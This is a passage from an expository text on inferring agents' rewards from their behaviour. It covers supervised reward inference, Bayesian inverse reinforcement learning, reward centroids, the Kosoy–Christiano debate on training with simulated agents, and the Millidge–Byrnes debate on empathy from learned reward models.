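Shah and colleagues found the optimal agent's results discouraging, because replacing the exact calculation with a learned network lowered the score by 11 points, which they thought outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But the exact calculation has an advantage there because it is the right model for that agent. On average over all twelve agents, it did much worse than the learned planner. Noise accounted for most of its poor performance, since it still scored at least 87% on every biased agent without noise.

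Shah and colleagues also tried a version without any known rewards, which adjusts the planner and the rewards together. It worked about as well as the other learned planner if the network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents. Without that initial training, it recovered only 2.6% of the available reward, but it still predicted the optimal agent's actions correctly 72% of the time when they moved the walls, against 62% for the planner trained on known rewards. The best predictor of behaviour had learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, which is the ambiguity Mindermann and Armstrong describe.

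### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to predict rewards from behaviour. Their training data cover many tasks, each with its own reward function. Each task has a set of recordings of an agent's behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. The recordings contain only what an onlooker would observe, without the agent's actions.

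The labelled states need not appear in the recordings. Suppose an agent points at a shelf to show where it wants a box. It never visits a state in which the box is on the shelf, but the data can still include that state with its reward. The recording helps the network identify the task, and the network learns from the labels how much reward each state has in that task.

The predictor has two parts. The first, an encoder, summarises the behaviour. Within it, a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, turns each recording into a list of 100 numbers. Another network then combines these lists, ignoring their order, into a single list of 256 numbers, ψ, that describes the task. The second part takes ψ and any state s and outputs a predicted reward g(s, ψ). The encoder has to run only once per task, however many states the observer scores.

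Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a batch of tasks, and a few recordings at random from each.
2. Encode the recordings to get ψ for each task.
3. Predict the rewards of that task's labelled states.
4. Compute the loss, the average of (g(s, ψ) − r(s))² over those states, where r(s) is the label.
5. Adjust the weights of both parts slightly to reduce the loss.

The observer can apply the trained predictor to a new agent without reward labels for that agent. After encoding recordings of the agent's behaviour, the observer can use the predictor to predict the reward of any state. An ordinary reinforcement learning program can then search for a policy that earns a high total predicted reward.

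The agents do not need to be good at getting what they want. If every training agent reaches for the opposite of what it wants, the network can learn to infer that an agent wants the opposite of what it reaches for. It could also infer the rewards of the perverse angler, who hates catching fish and always does what is worst for her, if it were trained on anglers of the same kind whose rewards were known. The observer assumes that the new agent's behaviour is related to its rewards in the same way as in the training data, instead of making an assumption about how agents plan.

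### What the predictions converge to

Since the loss is squared error, the best possible prediction is a conditional mean. For a state s and recorded behaviour T, it is

E[R(s) | T],

the average reward of s among all the tasks in which agents behave in this way. In Bayesian terms this is the posterior mean. The posterior is the set of probabilities that the possible reward functions have once the observer has taken the behaviour into account.

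Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the predictions converge to this average as the number of training tasks grows. They do so uniformly, meaning that the largest error over all states and all behaviour in the training distribution goes to zero. The theorem assumes that:

- the sets of possible states, observations and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and returns are bounded;
- rewards vary continuously from state to state;
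- the network's possible weights also form a compact set, and a common limit applies to how sharply its output can change with its input;
- some choice of weights produces the posterior mean exactly, and training finds the weights with the lowest squared error on the data;
- the new agent's reward and behaviour come from the same distribution as those in the training data;
- the labelled states can come from every part of the state space.

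Neural network training doesn't guarantee the lowest possible error, so the fourth assumption is an idealisation. The fifth is about the world, and a larger network or longer training run can't make it true. The number of tasks also has to grow. With a million labelled states from ten agents, we could describe those ten very precisely but would learn little about how rewards vary among agents who behave alike.

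The proof also shows that if every predicted reward is within δ of the posterior mean, the best policy for the predicted rewards loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2.

### Why maximising the average makes sense

The average reward may belong to no actual agent, so it is not obvious that a program should pursue it. The justification is that return is linear in reward. Fix a policy, and let w(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. These numbers depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function, so the policy's expected return under a reward function R is

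J(R) = Σₛ w(s) R(s).

Suppose the behaviour leaves several reward functions possible, and that Rᵢ has probability pᵢ. The policy's expected return over all of them is

Σᵢ pᵢ Σₛ w(s) Rᵢ(s) = Σₛ w(s) Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s).

The inner sum on the right is the average reward of state s. For every policy, the expected return therefore equals the return under the average reward function, so the same policies are optimal for both. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved this for environments with finitely many states, and Schwarzer and colleagues extended it to infinitely many.

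The policy with the highest expected reward may not be the best policy under any of the rewards the person might have. Suppose someone's behaviour leaves it equally likely that they value tea at 1 and coffee at −1, or the reverse, and that they value water at 0.2 either way. The averages are 0, 0 and 0.2, so a helper should bring water. If the helper could ask first, it could bring the right hot drink and earn 1. The result assumes that the policy receives no further evidence about the reward. It also assumes that the labels share a common unit, so an agent whose rewards are five times as large counts five times as much in the average.

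### The apple and the pear

The prediction comes partly from the behaviour and partly from the training data. Suppose agents choose between an apple and a pear. Some have rewards of 1 for the apple and 0 for the pear, and the others have 0 and −1. Both groups value the apple 1 more than the pear. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, both take the apple 73% of the time, so we can't tell the groups apart from their choices.

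Suppose 70% of the training agents belong to the first group and 30% to the second. The predictions approach

- apple: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- pear: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3

No agent has these rewards. With a 20/80 mix, the predictions would be 0.2 and −0.8. The predicted rewards for the two fruits differ by 1 with either mix, as the actual rewards do for every agent, but the predicted levels depend on the mix no matter how much data there is.

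The levels don't matter when choosing which fruit to bring, but they do when choosing between a pear and nothing (worth 0 to everyone). Both predictors recommend bringing nothing, which is right for the second group and harmless to the indifferent first group. Suppose the pear comes with a coin worth 0.5. The predictor trained on the 70/30 mix assigns the offer a value of −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 and recommends accepting it, while the one trained on the 20/80 mix assigns it −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 and recommends declining. Accepting is worth 0.5 to agents in the first group and −0.5 to agents in the second.

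Each predictor gives the best single answer for a population with the same mix as its training data. If the first predictor is used on a 20/80 population, it will accept for everyone and lose an average of 0.3 per offer. The fruit choices in the new population would look exactly like those in the training data, so they would not reveal that the mix had changed.

More informative behaviour would remove the problem. Given a choice between a pear and nothing, the first group would take the pear half the time and the second only 27% of the time. If the recordings included enough of these choices, the encoder could separate the groups, and the mix would no longer affect the predictions.

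The predictor also gets the difference of 1 right only because every training agent has that difference. If agents with different utility differences behaved alike, as the two anglers did, it would predict an average of those differences, which would depend on the mix of agents in the training data.

### Choosing the weights by hand

An observer without labelled examples can still average over the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour, but has to supply the weights. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, these come from a prior, which gives each reward function a probability before the observer sees any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational agent. They multiply the prior by the probability that such an agent would have produced the observed actions:

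posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × exp(α Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)).

Here Q* is the action's value in the Boltzmann rule, computed under R, and α corresponds to the earlier β. The full formula also divides by a factor that makes the action probabilities in each state sum to one. The posterior mean usually has no simple formula, so they estimate it by averaging many reward functions drawn from the posterior.

The prior can express what the observer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the observer knows nothing, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a prior with most of its weight at the extremes when a few states are goals. They also show that if the observer knows the whole policy and it is optimal, Ng and Russell's original method, which chooses a single reward function, amounts to finding the most probable one under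 a sharply peaked prior.

Suppose the observer starts with a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 for the apple and the pear, and has watched long enough to be sure that the apple's reward is 1 higher. The apple's reward can then be anything from 0 to 1, so the posterior mean is 0.5 for the apple and −0.5 for the pear. These levels come from the range the observer chose. A range of −1 to 3 would have given 1.5 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, and the helper would then bring a pear instead of nothing.

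Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, question whether the uniform prior is really neutral. They prove that it can favour some policies over others, because more of the allowed reward functions lead to them. They replace the limit on rewards with limits on the value of each state and on how much worse each action is than the best one. A uniform weighting over this new set gives every policy the same total weight. (For noisy agents, this holds for policies that take every action with at least some minimum probability.)

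The reward centroid is the average over the part of this set that fits the observed behaviour. It has a simple formula for each of the standard behaviour models:

| Behaviour model | Centroid for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | 1 if the agent takes a, 0 if not |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s) minus the log-probability of the likeliest action in s |

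These formulas leave out a positive scale factor and an added constant. The second formula follows from Cao and colleagues' formula, in which only V is free. The limits on V are symmetrical around zero, so the V terms cancel in the average and only the logarithm remains. For the even-handed agent in the two-state world, the centroid is the flat reward of −0.693, although more extreme rewards also explain its behaviour.

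Lazzati and Metelli use this weighting as a compromise between picking any reward that fits, which is too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one, which is too cautious. They don't claim that agents' rewards follow it. Giving every policy equal weight doesn't fully justify the compromise, because once the observer knows the policy, the average depends only on how the weights are spread among the rewards that explain that policy.

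In a new environment, planning with the centroid tends to repeat the agent's old actions. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in small grid worlds after reversing the effect of each movement. For example, the angler's centroid gives 1 for fishing a full pond, 1 for waiting at a low one, and 0 otherwise. In a drought, planning with it would leave her waiting beside the low pond forever, although fishing there is worth 1 to her.

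The three methods weight the possible rewards in different ways:

| Method | Source of the weights | Rewards for apple and pear |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised Reward Inference | Shares of agents in the training data | (0.7, −0.3) or (0.2, −0.8) |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | A prior the observer chooses | (0.5, −0.5) with a uniform prior from −1 to 1 |
| Reward centroid | Uniform, with limits on values and on differences between actions | (0, −1), up to scale and a constant |

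The centroid cannot help with the choice between a pear and nothing, because its overall level has no meaning and the method requires the new environment to have the same states and actions as the old one. The other two methods give an answer. Labelled data can make that answer right on average for a particular population, whereas an answer based on a prior chosen without evidence would be right on average only by luck.

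### Robot arms that point, circle and miss

Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. In "reach", the arm has to move to a goal position. In "pick-place", it has to grasp an object and carry it there. The goal was random and hidden. Unless stated otherwise, the training data covered 1,280 goals, each with 10,000 labelled states and usually 100 recordings.

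The experiments used several kinds of scripted, unhelpful demonstrator. A noisy one headed for the goal but sometimes moved towards a random place instead. Another reached for a consistently wrong position, such as the mirror image of the goal. The hardest drew a circle around the goal's mirror image, and the arm couldn't always reach the whole circle. For pick-place, another demonstrator reached towards the goal without touching the object.

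The score is 1 minus the remaining distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance, averaged over the episode. Even a perfect policy scores below 1 because it takes time to reach the goal. The method learned rewards from the reaching gestures alone, and these produced a pick-place score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or slightly below.

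Those imitation methods saw only the demonstrations for a single task, without the labelled data from other tasks. Their failure shows how badly copying a demonstrator who isn't doing the task can go, but the methods being compared did not have the same information.

With the circling demonstrators, the results depended heavily on the amount of labelled data:

| Training goals | Labelled states per goal | Reach | Pick-place |
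|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| True reward used | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Pick-place is difficult because its reward includes a large jump on success as well as small, precise rewards for approaching and grasping the object. (A jump also breaks the theorem's assumption of continuous rewards.) The network reduced its squared error most by fitting the jump, at the expense of the smaller rewards, and the resulting policies often failed to grasp the object. Schwarzer and colleagues got better results by gradually raising the share of pick-place examples during training. In other cases, the labelled states missed regions that the new policy went on to explore. The predicted reward could then have false peaks there, which the policy learned to reach. A low average error on the labelled states therefore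 doesn't ensure good behaviour, because the policy is trained to maximise predicted reward even where the prediction is wrong.

A variant that predicted the goal's coordinates instead of the rewards avoided much of this trouble, scoring about 0.76 on pick-place with only 80 training goals. But it requires the observer to already know that the reward depends on a single position, and in these tests it relied on a ready-made program to carry the object there. A predicted reward is also more useful if the environment changes, because a program can use it to plan again.

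Schwarzer and colleagues also reran the grid-world test of Shah and colleagues, using a version of their own predictor that takes the agent's whole policy as input. For all twelve kinds of agent, it matched or beat the learned planner and came close to the maximum score. They suggest it does better because it doesn't have to approximate a planner and then work backwards through the approximation. If so, the disappointing results of 2019 came more from the planning network than from the idea of learning from known rewards.

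All these tests used simulated agents that followed the same rule in training and in use. The robot demonstrations usually revealed the goal, or came close, once the network had learned how to read them. When only one reward function fits the behaviour, the average over fitting reward functions is the true reward, and the training mix hardly matters. The experiments show that the method can decode strange behaviour, but they do not test what happens when agents with different rewards act alike and the mix changes. The simulator also supplied exact reward labels, which nobody has for real people. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to replace them with estimates from occasional ratings, stated preferences or facial expressions.

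## Training on artificial agents and applying the result to people

Nobody has exact reward labels for people, but a programmer who writes a simulated agent chooses its rewards and therefore knows them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, proposed training a predictor on such agents and then applying it to humans. She wanted to give a powerful AI system a utility function inferred from people. Paul Christiano disputed the idea with her in the comments under "Notes from a Conversation on Act-Based and Goal-Directed Systems". The AI safety research institute MIRI listed that post as new on its forum in March 2016 (MIRI 2016).

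Christiano had suggested a different way to define the AI's goal, as whatever a simulated person would write down after deliberating for a very long time. Kosoy objected that no one could afford to run this simulation, and she saw nothing in its structure that a learning program could exploit. Her own procedure would produce its own training examples:

1. Draw a utility function at random from a chosen distribution.
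2. Build an agent that pursues it, and run the agent in an environment.
3. Record what an onlooker would see.
4. Train a predictor to recover the utility function from the record.
5. Give the predictor a record of human behaviour.

### Questions that come with their answers

A teacher who wants a hard factoring exercise can multiply two large primes, which gives her both the question and the answer without factoring anything. If factoring is hard, she still can't factor a large number that someone else picks.

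Kosoy calls a function generatable if a program can efficiently produce inputs paired with their outputs, or with estimates of the outputs that are right on average. The program need not be able to compute the output for an input it is given. She expected utility inference to be generatable. Inferring a utility function from behaviour is difficult, but a programmer who starts with the utility function only has to run the agent to get the matching behaviour.

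Kosoy's other notion is the optimal predictor, which she introduces in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) with a bet on whether the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is prime. About one in sixteen numbers of that size is prime. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little under one in four. The answer is already determined (the number is 271 × 28,099, so it isn't prime), but someone without time to work it out can still make a sensible estimate.

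An optimal predictor P makes the best estimates that limited computing time allows. If f is the true answer, then for every other efficient algorithm Q,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε.

The averages are taken over randomly sampled questions, "efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially, and ε becomes negligible as the problems and the computing time grow. Under the earlier convergence theorem, regression converges to the average reward among agents who behave alike, whereas an optimal predictor is guaranteed only to give the best approximation to such an average that an efficient program can compute.

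Kosoy proves that generatable problems have optimal predictors by constructing one through a kind of regression over programs. The method samples solved examples, runs every program up to a certain length on all of them for a limited time, and keeps the program with the smallest total squared error. With a length limit of 20 bits, it runs about two million programs on 160,000 examples. In the discussion with Christiano, Kosoy called this method grossly inefficient but thought a more practical learning algorithm could replace it.

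### Whether simulated agents can pass for people

The guarantee covers only questions like those sampled for training. Christiano argued that a record of human behaviour would qualify only if the training agents and their worlds were as sophisticated as people in the real world. Anyone able to simulate something even vaguely human-like would already have a powerful AI system, so the method would come too late to set that system's goals.

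He also pointed out that an observer of people should use evidence from the world around them, and that this evidence would be missing for invented agents. Kosoy responded by proposing to sample agents together with environments to which they are partly adapted. The predictor would see both during training and could learn how an agent's environment relates to its utilities. It would then receive observations of humans and the real world.

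Kosoy thought the training agents only had to be as complex as the AI's own models of people, not as detailed as a brain. Christiano replied that this set the standard too low, because an AI can often recognise an ability that it cannot reproduce. For example, it might see that people can solve Sudoku puzzles but not know how to solve them the way people do. Simulated people who couldn't solve the puzzles would then look different from real people.

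Kosoy suggested that a simulation could generate each puzzle from its solution and secretly give the solution to the simulated person. Christiano answered with random logic problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Problems built around a planted solution look different from problems that arise naturally, so the trick would be detectable.

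Some natural problems have no solution, so Kosoy asked how an observer could tell whether a problem was unsolvable or the solver had failed. Christiano proposed giving the solver 1,000 problems, each with a two-thirds chance of being solvable, and checking whether it solved at least half. About 667 would be solvable, and the number would almost never fall below 500. Kosoy granted that there might be problems for which no one can efficiently generate realistic questions with answers.

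She also argued that any AI that follows human values needs a reasonably good model of humans, and that programmers know how to train such models only on things they can sample. If some technique let the model extend beyond what they can sample, the same technique might let them infer utilities there too. Christiano thought that people might be able to train an AI to do what they want even where no one could build a good predictor of them.

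### The best possible guess can be poor

Kosoy argued that if the problem has an optimal predictor, her system would infer human values as well as any efficient method could. Christiano accepted this for unlimited training, but he thought the argument did not hold for the actual problem unless the training examples were as complex as the human case.

He added that an optimal prediction may still be inaccurate. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying primes is thought to be. Kosoy proves that if they exist, always guessing ½ is optimal for some yes-or-no questions. Every guess has a squared error of 0.25, and no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better. A predictor of utilities could likewise be optimal yet give the same score to outcomes a person loves and outcomes she hates. An AI trained to maximise those scores would not learn which of these outcomes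 to bring about.

Kosoy conceded the point and strengthened her requirement. A program should be able to generate a situation, wait for the AI to propose an action, and then efficiently estimate that action's utility. Her procedure seemed suited to this, since the programmer sampled the training agent's utility function and can use it to grade the AI's action. If actions can be graded efficiently under every utility function that might be sampled, then so can the task of watching an agent and acting on its behalf.

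### Knowing a utility function without being able to apply it

Christiano agreed that this nearly solved the problem of grading, but he doubted the condition. Even with a complete description of a utility function, an AI may be unable to work out a proposed action's utility. He imagined someone who strongly objects to text that contains a hidden message. The rule is clear, but a well-hidden message looks exactly like random text, so no efficient grader can enforce it. He admitted that the example had a weakness, because hiding a message takes more work than producing random text. He wanted to find a better example or understand why none exists.

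Kosoy limited her method, as a working hypothesis, to utility functions that a program can grade. She and Christiano also disagreed about whether human utilities are among them. Christiano said that people can pursue almost any abstractly defined goal, while Kosoy thought they could do so only for special kinds of goal. She gave the example of mathematics, where people's intuitions come from experience with proofs, so they can judge only statements with fairly short proofs or refutations. Christiano replied that a person could still try her best to satisfy the conclusions of an extremely long process of reflection, and that an AI that did the same would be good enough.

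By the end, they both accepted that training needs a usable grade for each proposed action. They still disagreed about whether anyone could generate examples as complex as real human life and whether human utilities allow such grading. Christiano considered the approach at best a fallback if methods with more direct feedback failed.

His objection about the training examples is the harder one to answer with better algorithms. An optimal predictor minimizes average error over the sampled agents, so it can still infer the wrong utilities for everyone who plans differently from them.

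### A sacrifice mistaken for a taste

Suppose a walker reaches a fork. The dry path has a reward of 0 and leads nowhere in particular. The muddy path leads to an orchard, where picking fruit has a reward of 3. Every training agent plans one step ahead, so it compares the paths without considering the orchard. The agents differ in how much they like mud, and they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. An agent whose reward for mud is m takes the muddy path with probability

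p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

From enough examples, the predictor learns to reverse this formula and estimate m as log(p/(1 − p)). This estimate works for every agent of the kind used in training.

The observer now applies the predictor to a person who dislikes mud (her reward for it is −1) but plans two steps ahead. Without discounting, the muddy path is worth −1 + 3 = 2 to her, so she takes it 88% of the time, and the predictor wrongly infers that her reward for mud is 2. In the orchard she has no later step to consider and picks fruit 95% of the time, so the predictor correctly infers a reward of 3 for fruit.

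The estimate implies that she likes mud, when she only puts up with it to get fruit. In general, the estimate is the true reward plus the value of whatever the person expects to follow. A helper that relied on this estimate would lead her through mud even where there is no orchard, at a loss of 1 each time. A helper that planned ahead with the inferred rewards would also count the fruit twice. It would value the muddy path at 2 + 3 = 5 and choose it over a dry path worth 4 to her, although the muddy path is worth only 2.

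Adding more one-step agents would not reduce the error, and testing the predictor on new one-step agents would not reveal it. Fencing off the orchard would show the difference:

| | Reward for mud | Steps planned | Takes muddy path | Takes it with the orchard fenced off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training agent | 2 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Person | −1 | 2 | 88% | 27% |

Adding two-step planners to the training data lets the predictor separate the two rows of the table only if the records also include walks with the orchard fenced off, both in training and for the person herself. Suppose two-step planners make up half the training data, and rewards of 2 and −1 for mud are equally common in both groups. Given only the 88%, the predictor then predicts 0.5, which is wrong for both rows.

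Kosoy's idea of pairing agents with environments they are adapted to would provide varied environments, but it could also make this mistake more likely. Among one-step agents in a world with orchards behind mud, those that enjoy mud get the most fruit. If adaptation favours them, the training data will contain many agents that like mud and few that would correct the predictor's mistake about the person.

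Shah and colleagues found a similar mismatch in grid worlds, where a network trained on optimal agents did far worse on noisy hyperbolic discounters than one trained on agents of that type.

A system trained in simulation can work in the real world when the simulations cover the real case. OpenAI trained a robot hand's controller in simulations with widely varied physical settings, and the controller then worked on a real hand. But an engineer can see when a real hand drops an object, while an observer who estimates that a walker's reward for mud is 2 has no true value to check the estimate against.

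### From synthetic users to real ones

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related kind of transfer with language models. The researchers trained a model to adapt its answers to a user after seeing a few of that user's choices between pairs of responses. All the training users were synthetic. Other language models produced more than a million preference judgements for users described in different ways, such as "family-oriented".

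During training, the model receives some of one user's judgements and has to predict others from the same user. In one version, it first writes a description of the user, then uses it to choose a response. A few judgements carry limited information, since eight yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user. Singh and colleagues limited the evidence to such judgements partly because this restriction can help a model trained on synthetic personalities work with real people.

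The researchers found that the synthetic data had to be both diverse and consistent. To vary the responses, they had a language model list several viewpoints on a question and then write answers from each. When a user's description was too vague to determine a preference, they refined it until it was specific enough.

The personalised responses beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time with synthetic users and 70% of the time with real people, where 50% would mean no advantage. The tests differed, so the 17-point difference does not measure the effect of moving to real people. The 87% is an average over film and book reviews, explanations for different levels of education, and open-ended questions, all scored by an automated judge. The human study covered only open-ended questions.

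The result shows that training on artificial users can help with real users, even though real users' preferences are presumably less tidy. It also changes the context for Christiano's first objection, because programmers can now produce vaguely human-like characters with little effort. As he expected, they need powerful AI systems to do it.

The evidence bears less directly on Kosoy's proposal. The real users stated which responses they preferred, so the model didn't have to infer whether an action was a sacrifice, a mistake or a pleasure. The 70% win rate measures how often people preferred the personalised answer, so a model could achieve it by roughly predicting someone's tastes, without estimating how much they value anything.

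## A predictor trained only on its own rewards

Reward labels can come from an agent's own experience as well as from simulated agents. A person who knows how much she enjoyed each of her lunches can learn to predict which lunches she finds rewarding, then apply what she has learned to someone else's lunch. Her prediction for the other person depends on how her predictor represents who is eating.

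### The same concepts for self and other

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that a predictor of this kind carries over to other people by default. His argument concerns the brains of mammals and birds. The cortex builds a detailed model of the world, while the brain's reward signals are few and simple. To plan, an animal must estimate the rewards of situations it has only imagined. Millidge thinks it does this with a learned reward model, in effect a regression from the cortex's description of a situation to the reward that followed.

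An animal's descriptions of "I eat" and "you eat" probably share many features. An animal with separate concepts for everything that happens to itself and to others would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience. If the reward model gives similar predictions for similar descriptions, it will predict some reward when another animal eats, even though only the animal's own meals have ever brought any.

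Millidge expects this carry-over to be stronger when the other individual is more like oneself, and he notes that people empathise less with more distantly related species. He also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food when doing so gave another rat a painful shock. Both findings fit his theory, but an evolved instinct to care about others would explain them just as well.

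### Two weights and one equation

The smallest predictor that can tell the two eaters apart is

reward = w₁ · eat + w₂ · eat · self.

Here "eat" is 1 when somebody eats, and "self" is an identity feature that equals 1 if the eater is the observer and 0 if it is anyone else. Suppose that each of the observer's own meals brings a reward of 1. These episodes require only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The prediction for another eater is w₁, which could be anything:

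| w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for the observer's meal | Prediction for another's meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows fit the observer's own meals perfectly, and more of those meals would not distinguish them, because "self" never varies. The learning method therefore determines which weights the predictor learns. Many methods favour small weights, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent from weights of zero reaches the same solution, because both inputs equal 1 at every meal and so both weights receive the same adjustments.

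The prediction of 0.5 also depends on how the observer codes the inputs. If "self" were 3 for the observer instead of 1, the smallest weights would be 0.1 and 0.3, and the prediction for another eater would be 0.1. If "self" were ⅓, the prediction would be 0.9. With two unrelated inputs, "I eat" and "someone else eats", the observer's meals would never affect the second weight, and the prediction would stay at 0. This agrees with Millidge's claim that carry-over depends on how much the two descriptions share, but the calculation doesn't use the other person's enjoyment.

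### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, disagrees with Millidge. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares tofu with feta. Both are foods, they look alike, and people can pick up either with a fork. But liking tofu does not make adults like feta, because they have learned that the two taste different.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu". In the first case he tastes the tofu and feels full, and in the second he tastes nothing and stays hungry. A world model that predicts well must distinguish situations with such different consequences. The reward model can then learn to assign value to the first and not the second.

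In the regression, the observer now sees other people's meals and labels them with her own reward, which is 0. This forces w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1. The weights can change quickly. Suppose they start at 0.5 each, other people's meals alternate with the observer's own, and each meal changes every active weight by a tenth of the prediction error. After 50 meals of each kind, w₁ has fallen to about 0.05.

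Byrnes concedes some carry-over at first. A child who likes tofu might feel positive about feta until the first bite, and a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. Byrnes doubts that the effect would last five minutes. The overlap in meaning does last, since people use the same concept of tofu to think about their own meal and Ahmed's, but he argues that this overlap alone gives nobody a reason to care about Ahmed's meal.

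Byrnes had raised the same objection in 2023 in the comments under Millidge's post. If seeing someone eat chocolate makes the brain predict a reward and no reward comes, the error should train the brain to stop predicting one. Millidge replied that people often do lose empathy with age and repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy survives, another mechanism may respond to the prediction with a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Millidge thus conceded much of Byrnes's point, because the carry-over would need something to maintain it. He still thought that evolution, or people training an AI system, could use it as a starting signal to build on.

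### A correct label for a different question

The label of 0 correctly records the observer's reward, and it would be the same whether Ahmed loved tofu or hated it. When w₁ reaches 0, the predictor has therefore learned that Ahmed's tofu brings the observer no reward, but nothing about what the tofu is worth to Ahmed. The early prediction of 0.5 or 1 was wrong about the observer's reward, though it might have been close to Ahmed's utility.

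Without the identity feature, the predictor must apply what it learned from the observer's meals to everyone else's. It becomes reward = w · eat, and fitting the observer's own meals gives w = 1, so it predicts 1 for Ahmed's meal whether or not he likes tofu. If the training data also contain other people's meals labelled 0, the prediction for every meal approaches the average label, which is 0.5 when half the meals are the observer's. That is the wrong value for the observer's reward from both kinds of meal, and it still isn't evidence of how much Ahmed likes tofu.

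Keeping the identity feature avoids this confusion but leaves Ahmed's utility undetermined, because the observer has no labels for it. She must assume that she and Ahmed are similar, for example that a meal is worth as much to him as the same meal would be to her. Under that assumption, she can train on her own meals alone and drop "self" from the inputs. Her estimate for Ahmed then comes from the assumption rather than the regression.

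### What could preserve the carry-over

Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Against empathy-by-default*, suggested another way empathy could arise. People are hard to predict, and the easiest way to predict someone may be to simulate them with one's own brain, which would produce some of the same feelings. Byrnes accepts that such simulations happen, but not that they make people care. In his view, the brain transfers a feeling from one thing to another only when the reason for the feeling applies to both. Someone who enjoys the feel of a fork sliding into tofu has good reason to expect the same pleasure from feta, but someone who wants tofu for its taste does not.

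Another commenter described winning a strategy game at the last moment, imagining the opponent's dismay and feeling glee. This example matters less as an objection when the goal is to infer utilities, because the player didn't share the opponent's dismay but still estimated how the opponent values losing. The estimate still assumes that the opponent's mind works like the player's.

A third commenter pointed out that the label for others' meals need not be 0. A young animal eats better when those who feed it are doing well. If each of their meals brings it an average reward of 0.3 through shared food, w₁ settles at 0.3. Here w₁ measures how useful their meals are to the young animal, which can differ greatly from what the meals are worth to them. Byrnes adds that kindness learned in this way should disappear once it stops bringing reward.

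In Byrnes's own theory of human sympathy, the correction does not happen. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that one of the brain's predictors learns only while a person attends to sensations from her own body. It learns to associate the concept of feeling stressed with actual stress. When she notices another person, her attention to her own body lapses for a fraction of a second. During that lapse, the predictor still produces an output, which reflects how the other person seems to feel, but it does not learn from the result. In the regression, this would mean computing a prediction for Ahmed's meals but leaving them out of the training data, so that w₁ depends only on the observer's own meals.

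This predictor takes feelings as inputs rather than events. If the observer's boss, Zoe, enjoys meetings that the observer finds stressful, the observer can still register Zoe as relaxed. The observer no longer needs to assume that she and Zoe like the same things. She only needs to assume that the same feeling is good or bad for both of them and that she has read Zoe's feeling correctly. Byrnes considers the details of the brain circuits speculative.

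Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, also distinguishes resemblance that affects predictions from resemblance that affects the reward itself. In his example, a person knows a spider is nearby but cannot see it. If only a visible spider triggered an unpleasant signal, she would eventually learn to feel better by closing her eyes. If the thought of a nearby spider also triggers the signal, the fear lasts because the training labels support it. Sympathy can last in the same way if another person's apparent pleasure produces a real reward, but this does not make it accurate. Byrnes notes that people who assume others are like themselves can end up wanting a friend to be in situations that they would enjoy but the friend would not.

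### What similarity has to supply

The observer can use Ahmed's choices to test part of the similarity assumption. Suppose she values tofu at 1 and feta at 0, and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she picks tofu 73% of the time. If Ahmed also picks tofu 73% of the time, his choices are consistent with the same utilities, but equally consistent with utilities of 11 and 10, or with 0.2 and 0 if he has β = 5. To conclude that his utilities are 1 and 0, the observer has to assume that he has the same β as she does and that they share at least one value, such as 0 for feta, which serves the same purpose as the economists' reference option.

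If Ahmed picks feta 73% of the time, he cannot have the same utilities as the observer if both follow the same choice rule. She could still assume that he likes feta as much as she likes tofu, and tofu as little as she likes feta, which gives him 1 for feta and 0 for tofu. This weaker assumption allows them to like different things, provided that they like their favourites equally.

### EMOTE

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024), in *EMOTE*, built a system on the weaker assumption that the two agents are analogous, meaning that for everything one values, there is something the other values to a similar degree. For example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining the liquorice as chocolate.

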